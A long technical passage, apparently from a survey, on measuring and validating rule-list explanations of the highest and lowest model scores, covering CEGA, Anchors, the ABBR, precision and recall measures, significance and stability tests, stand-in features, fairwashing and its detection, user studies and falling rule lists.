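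The last row shows a weakness of characteristic rules. Seeing a doctor has the highest recall of the three, but only because nearly everyone does it. A reader needs to compare the 96% in the tail with the 90% among all patients before deciding whether the condition distinguishes the tail.

The two measures are linked by the support and the size of the tail:

Tail recall = tail precision × support / share of cases in the tail

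A rule list that covers exactly as many cases as the tail contains has equal precision and recall. The difference between the two measures matters mainly for the individual rules in the list, which usually cover far fewer cases than the tail.

### From local explanations to characteristic rules

Alkhatib and colleagues' method, CEGA, builds characteristic rules from local explanations. It explains many predictions with Anchors, SHAP or LIME (which fits a simple linear model around one case), then turns each explanation into a list of the important conditions and the predicted class. The Apriori algorithm finds combinations that appear often in these lists, and CEGA keeps the rules that run from a class to a set of conditions.

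Because CEGA mines the explanations instead of the original data, its confidence means something different from the figures in the table above. A confidence of 90% for high blood pressure means that it appears in 90% of the lists for high scores, not that 90% of high-scoring patients have it. A feature like seeing a doctor is therefore less of a problem, because a good local explanation would leave it out if it doesn't affect the score.

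CEGA also simplifies its results by removing a rule if a shorter version has higher confidence. This removes unhelpful conditions from discriminative rules, but it affects characteristic rules much more, because adding a condition can never raise the share of lists that contain all the conditions. If 90% of the lists contain high blood pressure and 70% contain both high blood pressure and a high BMI, CEGA drops the pair. It keeps a longer characteristic rule only when the extra condition doesn't lower that share. The output will therefore mostly consist of single common features, without showing which of them occur together. An analyst who wants to separate the old, inactive patients from the severely obese 40-year-olds would have to turn this filter off.

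Alkhatib and colleagues compared CEGA with Anchors and with GLocalX, which merges similar local rules into fewer, more general ones. They tested the methods on 20 datasets, explaining XGBoost models, which combine many decision trees. Rules from CEGA and Anchors matched the models' predictions significantly better than rules from GLocalX, but CEGA and GLocalX needed significantly fewer rules than Anchors. CEGA's rules also matched the predictions consistently better when the local explanations came from SHAP or Anchors than when they came from LIME.

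Measuring agreement required turning each set of rules into a classifier. The experiments used naive Bayes, a simple way of combining evidence from several rules. The fidelity scores therefore depend partly on this step, which someone reading the rules doesn't carry out. The experiments also covered ordinary yes/no predictions, not tails. With SHAP or LIME, CEGA makes a separate list for each class from every case. This should help with tails, because the nine tenths of cases outside the tail can't crowd out the explanations of the highest scores.

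## Measuring whether the rules are faithful to the model

Alkhatib and colleagues measured how often rules led to the same yes/no prediction as the model. This agreement is a poor guide to a tail, because most cases lie outside it. If the upper tail is a tenth of all cases, a rule list that covers no cases still agrees with the model on the other 90%. An explanation of a tail is faithful if the cases it covers are mostly the cases at that end of the model's ranking. This must also hold for held-out data, which the analyst did not use to find the rules.

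### Three measures for a tail

The main measures are ABBR (the mean rank of the covered cases divided by N), tail precision and tail recall, all calculated on held-out data. Here are three groups from a ranking of 100 cases, where the upper tail consists of ranks 91 to 100:

| Ranks covered | Support | ABBR | Tail precision | Tail recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86 to 95 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
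| 92 to 100, and 41 | 0.10 | 0.905 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 81 to 100 | 0.20 | 0.905 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

All three have the same ABBR, although the first misses the five highest cases and the second includes one from the lower half of the ranking. The third contains the whole tail and the ten cases just below it, and no other group of 20 has a higher ABBR.

Tail precision matters most to someone who applies the rules to a new patient and wants to know how likely that patient is to be in the tail. An auditor who wants to know whether the rules miss some kinds of high-scoring patient needs tail recall. ABBR measures how far down the ranking the mistakes are, which precision and recall do not. If the second group contained rank 1 instead of rank 41, its precision and recall would stay at 0.9, but its ABBR would fall to 0.865.

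Like ABBR, the other two measures have a chance level. For a random group of cases, tail precision on average equals the tail's share of all cases, and tail recall on average equals the group's support.

The F1 score combines precision and recall by taking their harmonic mean. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) reports it alongside precision. The F1 scores for the three groups are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.67. Cohen's kappa instead corrects the rate of agreement for chance. The first group, the third group and the empty list all agree with the model on 90 of the 100 cases, but their kappas are 0.44, 0.62 and 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses a kappa of at least 0.8 as one of four tests of whether a simple description matches a model. Only the second group, with a kappa of 0.89, would pass this test.

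### What to hold out

The cases used to find and test the rules should be new to the model. A random forest often gives more extreme scores to its training cases than to new ones, because its trees were fitted to the training outcomes. Rules found in the training data may therefore describe cases that the forest has partly memorised.

The analyst also has to decide what counts as the tail in the held-out data. A hospital with places for a tenth of its patients should take the top tenth of the held-out patients by score. A bank that rejects everyone above a fixed score should use that score as the cutoff, even if slightly more or less than a tenth of the held-out applicants exceed it.

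A held-out result is still an estimate. If a rule list covers 100 held-out cases and 80 of them are in the tail, the standard error of its precision is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04, so the true precision could easily be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. ABBR usually has a smaller standard error. If the standard deviation of the covered ranks is a tenth of N, the standard error of ABBR over the same 100 cases is about 0.01.

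### Why the best rule looks too good

A search picks the rule that did best on the data it used, usually partly by luck, so the rule's measured consistency tends to be too high. Suppose an analyst tries 1,000 rules that each cover 100 cases and have a true consistency of 60%. By chance, their measured consistencies will have a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. If the results are independent, the best rule's measured consistency will typically be about 76%, or 3.2 standard deviations above the average. On new data, its consistency will be around 60%.

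If each rule covered 400 cases, the excess would be half as large, about eight points. The drop also tends to be smaller in practice because real rules cover many of the same cases, so there are fewer independent chances of a lucky result. Some rules are also truly better than others, so the top rule's score depends less on luck.

Yao and colleagues measured this drop for two ways of choosing a rule. They generated 1,000 random rules of up to five conditions, each with a support of at least 2%. From these, they picked the rule with the highest ABBR on the training data and the rule with the highest consistency at one threshold. They then calculated how far the consistency of each fell from the training data to the test data, and repeated the experiment over 500 splits. The drops are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

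| Predicted outcome | Drop for the best rule by ABBR | Drop for the best rule by consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 0.3 ± 0.1 | 1.1 ± 0.2 |
| Diabetes | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.0 |
| Loan default (FICO) | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 2.8 ± 1.1 |
| Hospital readmission | 0.7 ± 0.1 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |
| Reoffending | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 1.1 ± 0.3 |
| Schizophrenia | 1.5 ± 0.2 | 1.0 ± 0.2 |

The rule ABBR chose held up better on five datasets. On schizophrenia, it dropped 50% more than the other rule. The paper's table lists this as an improvement of −50%, but some copies omit the minus sign. The intervals for schizophrenia don't overlap, so this exception is unlikely to be due to chance.

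Yao and colleagues attribute ABBR's advantage to cases near the threshold, since a rule can look consistent when its borderline cases happen to fall on the right side. This is plausible, but they don't explain why schizophrenia is different. The schizophrenia dataset is one of the two smallest, and the rule ABBR chose had its largest drops on those two.

The test also favours ABBR in one respect. It measures how far a rule's consistency drops from the training data to the test data, and one rule was chosen for its consistency on the training data, so any luck in that figure adds directly to its drop. A more even comparison would also measure how far each rule's ABBR drops. A small drop doesn't make a rule good either, since a rule that covers everyone has almost no drop. Yao and colleagues don't report how consistent the chosen rules were on the test data.

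### Testing many rules at once

When a search returns many rules, some may be flukes and others near-copies. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) deals with both problems, but it looks for groups on which a classifier performs unusually badly or well rather than groups with unusual scores, so it needs the true outcomes. One of its performance measures is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a random positive case in the group scores higher than a random negative one.

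The significance test has four steps:

1. Divide the data at random into four equal parts, for training the classifier, finding groups, testing their significance and evaluating the results.
2. For each group, draw 1,000 random sets of cases from the third part, with the same size and the same mix of outcomes as the group.
3. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of these random sets on which the classifier's performance is at least as unusual as on the group.
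4. Correct for the number of groups with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries even if the groups overlap.

For 100 groups and a limit of 5%, the correction compares the k-th smallest p-value with about 0.0001 × k. It accepts every group up to the last one that passes. A single group with a p-value of 0.001 would therefore fail, although it would pass easily if it were the only group tested.

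Many groups with a large drop in AUC fail the significance test. In one search of the income data, the top five groups contained 27 people on average, and the classifier's AUC on them was 0.92 lower than on everyone, but none of the five was significant. When Siegl and colleagues gave weight to group size and class balance and penalised redundancy, the top five contained 6,492 people on average and the difference in AUC shrank to 0.06, but 77 of the 100 groups found were significant. On datasets with fewer than 2,500 cases for the search, the test discarded almost all groups.

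To reduce redundancy, SubROC subtracts from a rule's score the highest score of any shorter version. "Age above 60 and BMI above 30" then gets credit only for what it adds to the better of its two conditions. This doesn't guarantee varied results, because the penalty compares a rule only with its own shorter versions, and two differently worded rules for the same people can both remain in the results. In the same search, the average overlap between pairs of top-five groups rose from 0.48 to 0.61, where overlap is the number of cases that both rules cover divided by the number that at least one covers.

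This test is too easy to be useful for tails, because almost any rule that a search returns would pass. The ABBR of a random group of 100 cases has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a rule with an ABBR of 0.90 is about 14 standard deviations above 0.5. Drawing the random sets from the cases that a shorter version of the rule covers would make the test harder.

Suppose "BMI above 30" covers 200 held-out cases with an ABBR of 0.80, and their ranks have a standard deviation of 0.15 × N. Adding the condition "high blood pressure" leaves 100 of those cases. A random half of the 200 would have an ABBR within about 0.02 of 0.80 in 95% of draws. If the longer rule has an ABBR of 0.84, the extra condition adds something, but if it has 0.81, the difference could be due to chance.

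### Stability

A faithful description can still depend heavily on which cases happened to be in the data. To measure stability, the analyst draws new samples from the search data, repeats the whole search on each and compares the results.

*MOSS* (2025) compares the rules themselves with the Dice–Sørensen coefficient, which is twice the number of shared rules divided by the total number in both sets. Two lists of five rules with three in common therefore score 6/10, or 0.6. The coefficient's weakness for explanations is that it depends on wording. Among the ten diabetes patients, "age above 60" and "high blood pressure and exercise below 20" share no condition, but both cover exactly the patients ranked 6, 9 and 10. "BMI above 30" and "BMI above 31" look almost identical, but the first covers six patients and the second only four.

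It is therefore better to apply all the lists to the same held-out cases and average the overlap between pairs of lists. The overlap is about 0.05 for two random groups that each contain a tenth of the cases, and 1 for two identical groups.

High overlap partly results from high fidelity. Suppose the tail is a tenth of all cases, and two lists each cover a tenth of all cases with a precision of 0.9. Each list then covers nine tenths of the tail, so they share at least eight tenths of it, and their overlap is at least 0.67. At a precision of 0.6, the overlap could be as low as 0.11. Stability is most informative when precision is moderate, because the lists might then describe quite different parts of the tail.

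The wording of the rules still matters to a reader who wants to know which features are important. If half the lists use BMI and the other half use difficulty walking, the choice of feature is unstable even when the lists cover nearly the same patients. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) shows that a method can be faithful without being robust. On one dataset, Anchors had the highest faithfulness score of six methods, at 0.87, but a robustness score of only 0.18, while the most robust method scored 0.91.

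The analyst should keep the model fixed in these tests, because otherwise a change in the rules might come from a change in the model. Retraining the model is a separate test of whether the rules describe only this model or would describe any good model for the same task.

### Real cases or generated ones

Fidelity also depends on the population used to measure it. Suppose a model puts everyone with heart disease in the upper tail unless they are under 40. If only 2% of real heart patients are under 40, the rule "heart disease" has a tail precision of 98%. But if a program generates patients by drawing age and heart disease independently, and 30% of the population is under 40, the same rule's precision falls to 70%, even though the model hasn't changed.

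The 95% precision guarantee behind Anchors applies to altered cases, which Müller and colleagues note can come from a purely synthetic distribution. An anchor's precision on real patients may therefore be higher or lower than the published figure.

An analyst who wants to describe who is in the tail should measure fidelity on real cases from the population the model is used on. Generated cases are better for testing a promise to an individual, such as "anyone with these features will be refused". The cut-off for the tail should still come from real cases, since the top tenth of generated patients may start at a very different score. Geng and colleagues, who test rules on generated cases, acknowledge that estimating a realistic distribution is still unsolved, partly because features depend on one another.

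### Tests with known answers

None of these measures can show whether rules match a model's own logic. To test that, researchers use models whose logic they already know.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Loan Credit Evaluation Method Based on Rule Representation Learner*, used 100,000 loans to train a neural network whose hidden layer converts exactly into rules. They then treated the network as a black box and used Anchors to explain its predictions of default. One anchor included the condition that the loan amount was at least 9.5 (probably the logarithm of the amount in dollars), but the rules that the network had applied to this borrower contained no such condition. They conclude that the anchor was wrong and could lead the borrower to ask for a smaller loan to no effect.

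This evidence is weaker than it looks because the study gives a single example and doesn't report how often such conflicts occurred. The network also uses the loan amount. One of its published rules favours borrowers with an individual application, a last payment of at least 8.0 and a loan amount below 9.2, so a borrower who asks for 9.5 or more can't satisfy it. If this borrower met the other two conditions, the size of the loan contributed to the prediction, and a smaller loan would have helped. A fair test has to define in advance whether a correct condition is one in the rules that applied to the case or one that would change the score.

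Geng and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 1,000 random classifiers for each of four lengths. Each classifier was itself a single rule with two, four, six or eight conditions, and the explanation had to recover that rule. Their two methods based on counterfactuals did so every time. Anchors and Rudin and Shaposhnik's method often left out a necessary condition. The share of their rules that included all the conditions was:

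| Conditions in the classifier | Anchors | Rudin and Shaposhnik's method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.7% | 44.6% |
| 6 | 7.8% | 1.3% |

Even when Anchors included every condition, it usually added unnecessary ones. Rudin and Shaposhnik's method, by contrast, looks for the shortest rule without exceptions in the data. If every real customer who meets five of the conditions also meets the sixth, the method will leave out the sixth and still describe all the real customers correctly. The test is therefore a good measure of how well a method recovers a model's logic, but it is too strict for judging a description of who scores high.

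Another approach is to plant a pattern in a real model's scores and check whether a search finds it. Siegl and colleagues chose a random group of 54 people in the income data and reversed the order of their scores, which reduced the classifier's AUC for the group from 0.90 to 0.10. With the full set of safeguards, a search by AUC ranked rules that closely matched this group highest, while a basic search missed it. Even with a pattern this extreme, the result depended on the quality measure. Searches with two other performance measures returned only groups whose overlap with the planted one was below 0.1.

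Planting a pattern in the training data is riskier, because the model may not learn it. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a neural network whose decisions disagree with the importance scores derived from its synthetic training data. Evaluating against those scores would penalize an accurate explanation of the network. *AIDE* (2024) avoids this by first checking that the model has learned the pattern. In one experiment, the planted rule was that all French messages are spam, and the explanations were evaluated only after tests showed that the model had learned it.

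Some methods need only a table of cases and scores, so the analyst can test them without a model. For example, the analyst can choose a short rule, then give each case that satisfies it a random score between 0.9 and 1 and every other case a random score between 0 and 0.9. Because this rule describes the upper tail perfectly, the search or its candidates are at fault if Rule List Search returns different rules with a lower held-out ABBR.

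### Recent benchmarks

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare rule methods on many models, but they measure how well rules match predicted classes, not the highest and lowest scores. Müller and colleagues argue that testing a method on one model per dataset isn't enough, because equally accurate models can make the same predictions for different reasons, and some models are harder to explain than others. They trained 50 well-performing models for each of 14 tasks and report the average and spread of each measure. Their method, CFIRE, builds rules from local explanations and found suitable rules for nearly all 700 models. They also check whether a method produces at least one rule for every class, which Anchors may fail to do if the user allows too few rules.

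A simple method can rank close to the best one in fidelity. *RCProb* (2026) ranks five methods by their fidelity to random forests on 23 datasets. RCProb itself came first with an average rank of 2.22, and a plain decision tree came third with 2.43. More rules don't necessarily bring higher fidelity. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) explains models that classify the nodes of a network. On the Cora dataset, one method matched 90.7% of the model's predictions with 77 rules, while another matched only 78.6% with 318.

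Rules for opposite predictions can also contradict each other. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) generated anchors for four types of model on each of three datasets. In all 12 combinations, some anchors for different predictions could apply to the same case. The problem was least common for random forests and most common for logistic regression.

The rules for the highest scores and the rules for the lowest scores can cover the same patient, in which case at least one of the two lists is wrong about that patient. Suppose each list covers 100 patients, and 30 patients appear in both. At least 30 of the 200 assignments are then wrong, so the average precision of the two lists can't exceed 85%.

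### An evaluation protocol for both tails

An analyst can combine these checks as follows:

1. Set aside cases that the model did not train on, and divide them into one part for finding rules, one for choosing among them and one for the final measurements.
2. Fix the size of each tail in advance, based on how people use the scores. Check for ties at both ends, especially at a score of 0.
3. Search for each tail separately, with the ranks reversed for the lower one.
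4. On the final part, report the support, ABBR, tail precision and tail recall for each tail, with confidence intervals. Next to the ABBR, give its ceiling at that support and its value on the data used for the search.
5. Compare the results with those of the best single condition and a small decision tree at about the same support.
6. Repeat each search on at least 20 resampled versions of the search data. Report the average overlap between the covered cases and how often each feature appears.
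7. Count the cases that the rules for both tails cover.
8. Plant a known rule in artificial scores for the same cases, and check that the search finds it.
9. If anyone will use the rules to make promises to individuals, look for exceptions among generated cases too.

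## Why rules that match the scores can still mislead

Readers can draw false conclusions from a rule list even if it closely matches the model's scores on held-out data. A common cause is that the rules include a stand-in feature, which the model doesn't use but which tends to occur with a feature that it does.

### Stand-in features

Suppose a model uses only feature x1, which is true for 20% of people. It gives all of them a high score and everyone else a low one. Another feature, x2, is true for 90% of the people with x1 and for 2.5% of the rest. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

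| | x2 true | x2 false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 true (high score) | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| x1 false (low score) | 20 | 780 | 800 |

The rule "x2" matches the scores well, even though changing a person's x2 never changes their score. The rule covers 200 people, so its support is 0.20, and 180 of them have high scores, so its consistency is 0.9. If tied cases share their mean rank, its optimality ratio is 0.875, which is higher than the 0.84 that Yao and colleagues' rule lists reached for hospital readmission.

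The rule is correct for 90% of the people it covers, so more data wouldn't reveal the problem. The analyst has to change the inputs. If the analyst keeps x2 true and fills in the rest of each row from random people, as in Anchors, only 20% of the altered cases score high, the same share as in the whole population.

Suppose the score is a risk of default, x1 is a record of missed payments and x2 is living in a certain district. An auditor learns from the rule that nine in ten residents of the district get high risk scores. That is worth knowing even if the model ignores addresses, because it shows whom the model affects. But it doesn't show that the model uses addresses. If the model ignores them, deleting them from the data wouldn't change any score. An applicant from the district can still guess that their score is probably high, but they couldn't lower it by moving.

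The situation is worse if x1 is race, because the district rule then describes the scores well without mentioning the feature that produces them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that this can happen even with perfect fidelity, when the explanation matches the model on every case. In their proof, the model uses a feature that readers would object to, and the explanation uses a harmless feature that always has the same value as the first.

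They also give a bound for imperfect stand-ins. An explanation is "acceptable" if it includes the features that readers expect and leaves out those they object to. There is always an acceptable explanation whose rate of disagreement with the model is at most

e + 2r + a

Here, e is the disagreement of the best explanation of any kind, r is how often the best acceptable model disagrees with the actual one, and a is the extra error from explaining that acceptable model with an acceptable explanation. In the example, e and a are 0 and r is 0.04, because x1 and x2 differ for 40 of the 1,000 people. The bound therefore guarantees at least 92% agreement, and the rule "x2" reaches 96%.

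### Choosing among explanations that fit equally well

Stand-ins are one reason several different rule lists can fit the same model. Lakkaraju and Bastani trained a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then built three rule-based explanations of it. The first mentioned race, gender, previous time in jail and missed court dates, and agreed with the model on 98.9% of held-out cases. The second left out race and gender but kept jail time and missed court dates, which the model did not use, and reached 98.2%. The third used none of the four features and reached 97.3%. Because these differences are so small, an analyst needs some other reason to choose one explanation.

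Greco, Karolczak and colleagues (2026), in *PREF-XAI*, propose letting the user's preferences decide. They mine rules that apply to one prediction of a neural network and keep only those with no exceptions in the data, so fidelity can't separate the candidates. The user puts a few of these rules in order of preference. The method then looks for weights that reproduce this order in the formula

Rule's value = weights of the features it mentions + w₁ × support + w₂ × confirmation − w₃ × length

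Confirmation is the share of cases in the predicted class that meet the rule's conditions, minus the share of cases outside that class that meet them. Many sets of weights usually reproduce the user's ranking of the rules. Greco and colleagues either take the set that separates the ranked rules most clearly or average 10,000 randomly sampled sets. They then use the weights to rank all the candidate rules, including those the user hasn't ranked.

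In an example with breast cancer data, a simulated user ranked 10 of 15 rules. The method's top five were the same as the user's true top five and included two rules that the user had not ranked. (The paper gives a rank correlation of 0.41 between the two full rankings, but they differ only in the order of three neighbouring pairs, which makes it 0.94.)

The recovered weights were less accurate. The simulated user cared about support and hardly at all about confirmation, but the method gave support no weight and confirmation a large one, so confirmation stood in for support as x2 had for x1. Greco and colleagues attribute this to a strong correlation between the two measures. For rules without exceptions, confirmation is support divided by the share of cases in the predicted class. Both measures therefore put such rules for one class in the same order, and a ranking of them can't show which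 measure the user cares about.

In tests on three datasets, the method placed an average of 1.3 to 5.4 new rules above the best one that the user had ranked. Ranking 7 to 12 rules was a reasonable compromise between accuracy and effort. But the users were all simulated, and their preferences followed the same formula that the method fits. The tests therefore don't show how well the method would work for real people, which Greco and colleagues leave to future work.

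Letting users choose the explanation they prefer is also risky. A judge who expects missed court dates to matter may prefer the bail explanation that mentions them, even though the model ignores them. When explaining a tail, it would be safer to let users choose only among lists with nearly the same held-out ABBR, and to tell them if equally good lists include race or gender.

### Explanations that make an unfair model look fair

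A dishonest company can exploit the same freedom. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group without justification. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that twice the income would have secured the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would have too. The applicant then has no grounds to contest the decision. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), having several explanations to choose from often makes it easy to avoid sensitive features.

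Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, automated this kind of selection for rule lists. They define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. In their main scenario, a group of people complains about a company's decisions, and the company looks for a rule list that fits those decisions but appears fairer. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in the share of positive predictions. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for ordered rule lists with a low value of

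(1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

A higher β gives fairness more weight relative to fidelity. For each dataset, they tried 12 settings and generated 50 lists with each. From the lists that were at most half as unfair as the model, a random forest, they chose the one with the highest fidelity:

| Data | Model's unfairness | Rule list's unfairness | Fidelity |
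|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by gender | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending, by race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The reoffending list disagrees with the model about one person in four, so a careful auditor would probably reject it. The income list is more convincing. But when Aïvodji and colleagues used an auditing tool to rank the features by their influence on predictions, gender came second for the forest and last for the income list.

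Predictions about individuals were even easier to justify. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women in the income data who had received an unfavourable prediction from the model and whose neighbourhoods of similar people showed a gender gap. With β = 0.9, they found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same prediction as the model but showed no gender gap in her neighbourhood.

An explanation of a tail leaves similar room for manipulation. In this invented example, the model's upper tail contains 100 of 1,000 people, and a rule list also covers 100:

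| Group | People | In the tail | Covered by the list | Covered and in the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 500 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

The model puts people from group A in the tail 1.5 times as often as people from group B, but the list covers both groups at the same rate. The list's tail precision and tail recall are both 0.9. All its misses are in group A, and all its false inclusions are in group B. An auditor who has the scores can catch this by counting the people from each group in the tail itself.

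Aïvodji and colleagues noticed in early experiments that such lists tended to fit new people slightly less well, which might have helped auditors detect them. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with four datasets and several kinds of black box, made this seem less promising. When the explanations were logistic regressions at most half as unfair as the model, their fidelity exceeded 92% for income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for reoffending and 90% for credit card default. The credit card models had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04 to begin with, so that result is less impressive than it looks.

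The manipulated explanations worked about as well for people the company had not considered when building them. Many also fitted other models. One income explanation agreed with the neural network it was built for on 95% of cases, and with three other models on 93% to 95%. An auditor therefore can't rely on a drop in fidelity to reveal the manipulation, even after collecting new cases or after the company updates its model.

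### How misleading rules change trust

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how people react to such explanations. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model for bail decisions should use. The students most wanted it to use previous time in jail and missed court dates, and they objected most to race and gender. The bail model described earlier uses race and gender but ignores the other two.

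In the main study, 41 of the students saw either the model itself, which was a readable set of rules, or one of the three explanations. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked them whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it:

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four features | 98.9% | 10% |
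| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the two they wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between about 10% and at least 70% is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap occurred even though Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. In their written reasons, the students mostly referred to whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

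One possible defence is to let people query the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the other six students a tool that could show, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the defence works.

### Detecting manipulated explanations

Another defence is to compare fidelity across groups. In the invented example with 1,000 people, the list's precision is 1.0 in group A and 0.8 in group B, while its recall is 0.83 in group A and 1.0 in group B. The cherry-picking paper warns that an honest but imperfect explanation will also show some such differences, and that nobody can rule out fairwashing completely. In 2021, Aïvodji and colleagues suggested measuring the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity explanations. If some look much fairer than the model, the company could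 choose a misleading one.

In another kind of attack, the company changes the model instead of the explanation. The model scores real people unfairly but gives harmless answers for the artificial cases that LIME and SHAP generate. A search of real cases and their scores avoids this attack, but methods that test rules on generated cases might be vulnerable.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduces AXE, which scores an explanation by how accurately the features it marks as important predict the model's output. When *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) replicated the attack, AXE always gave the correct explanation a better score than the manipulated ones. That test used lists of important features, not rules. The same idea would distinguish x1, which predicts every score in the earlier example, from x2, which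 predicts 96% of them, unless x1 and x2 always had the same value.

### Checking the group against outcomes

Even an honest rule that describes the model perfectly may describe a group that the model is wrong about. Suppose a list with two rules that don't overlap covers the following held-out patients, whose outcomes are known:

| Rule | Patients | In the upper tail | Mean score | Developed diabetes |
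|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 55 | 0.90 | 53 (88%) |
| B | 40 | 36 | 0.90 | 16 (40%) |

Both rules have a tail precision of at least 0.9, but the scores are about right for patients under rule A and far too high for those under rule B. The standard error of the 40% is about 8 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. From the overall rate of 69%, an analyst would have concluded only that the scores were somewhat too high. Analysts should therefore report outcomes for each rule, which also helps them find where a model fails.

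A check against outcomes has to use the outcome that matters. In the care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, a check against costs would have missed the problem, because the model was meant to predict costs. Decisions can also distort outcomes, as aggressive treatment did for the pneumonia patients with asthma. Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome, so a bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

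### What user studies have measured

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They asked 26 students to predict a model's output for new cases, first without explanations and then after seeing one or two. The students could answer "I don't know". Multiplying the published precision by the share of questions answered gives the approximate share of all questions that they got right or wrong:

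| Explanations seen | Income: right | Income: wrong | Reoffending: right | Reoffending: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| One from LIME | 61% | 28% | 54% | 1% |
| One anchor | 43% | 0% | 24% | 1% |
| Two from LIME | 71% | 8% | 46% | 17% |
| Two anchors | 54% | 8% | 43% | 2% |

Students who had seen one anchor made almost no mistakes, but they gave no more right answers about income than students without explanations, and fewer than half as many about reoffending. The anchors mainly helped them recognise when they didn't know. Students took 13 seconds per income prediction after one anchor, compared with 28.5 seconds after one LIME explanation. These results seem promising for rules about a tail, which also give no precise answer for cases they don't cover.

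*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) tested three ways of presenting rules that described a neural network for predicting depression, using 33 participants. The paper's own method, MUSE, divides patients into groups and gives a few rules for each group. With MUSE, participants answered 94.5% of the questions correctly and took an average of 160 seconds per question. They answered 89.2% correctly with an unordered set of rules, averaging 231 seconds, and 83.7% with an ordered list, averaging 369 seconds. When 11 other participants saw explanations built around the features in each question, accuracy rose to 98.3% and the average time fell to 78 seconds.

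Lakkaraju and colleagues graded participants' answers against the explanation, not against the neural network itself. A participant who correctly applied a wrong rule would have received full marks, so the study measures how readable the rules are. Neither study tested whether people made better decisions with rules.

### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, who developed the exception-free rules with Shaposhnik, recommends avoiding the problem by using an interpretable model from the start. In her 2019 paper, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, she argues that an explanation that always agreed with the model could replace it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong about some cases. She also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful features.

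Ribeiro and colleagues reply that rule-based models are unsuitable for most text and image tasks, which have too many possible features, and that they are sometimes not accurate enough. The first objection matters little for diabetes or loan data, where the features are already meaningful. A hospital could test the second by having its model and its rule list each select 100 patients. If about as many in each group later develop diabetes, the hospital could use the rules and drop the model.

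A stronger reply is that the analyst may not control the model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues point out that building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains and uses it. An outside auditor who can obtain only inputs and scores has to work with the existing model. Their results show that the auditor should build the explanation from those scores rather than accept one from the company.

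A hybrid model is a compromise in which rules decide some cases and the black box decides the rest. Suppose rules for both tails cover 400 of 1,000 loan applicants and agree with the black box on 95% of them. Letting the rules decide those cases changes 20 decisions, or 2% of the total. Those 400 people get an explanation that is exactly right, because the rules now make their decisions. If the rule "x2" decides that someone is high-risk, x2 is the actual reason, even if it was only a stand-in for what the black box used. The black box still decides the other 600 cases, which may include the most difficult ones.

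### Falling rule lists

A model can also be designed so that its highest-risk groups are easy to read. *Falling Rule Lists*, the source of the earlier test of simulated annealing, describes such a model. It is an ordered list in which the estimated risk never rises from one rule to the next. The algorithm learns the list from actual outcomes, not from another model's scores. An invented example for 1,000 patients might be:

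| Order | Rule | Patients it decides | Risk of diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart disease and BMI above 35 | 30 | 70% |
| 2 | Otherwise, high blood pressure and BMI above 30 | 120 | 40% |
| 3 | Otherwise, age above 60 | 250 | 20% |
| 4 | Everyone else | 600 | 6% |

A clinic with 150 places can take everyone covered by the first two rules. About 69 of them, or 46%, would be expected to develop diabetes, compared with 15.5% of all patients. The model itself uses these two rules to select the patients, so nobody has to search for a description of the upper tail or measure its fidelity.

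The format has drawbacks, however. Everyone under the same rule gets the same score, so a clinic with 100 places needs another way to choose 70 of the 120 patients under the second rule. The lowest-risk group is defined only by not matching any earlier rule. Readers also have to remember that the 40% applies only to patients who don't meet the first rule. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' study, the ordered list was the slowest format to read.

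A falling rule list also can't show what causes diabetes. If a patient under the first rule lowers their BMI from 36 to 29, their score will fall, but whether their actual risk falls by the same amount is a medical question.
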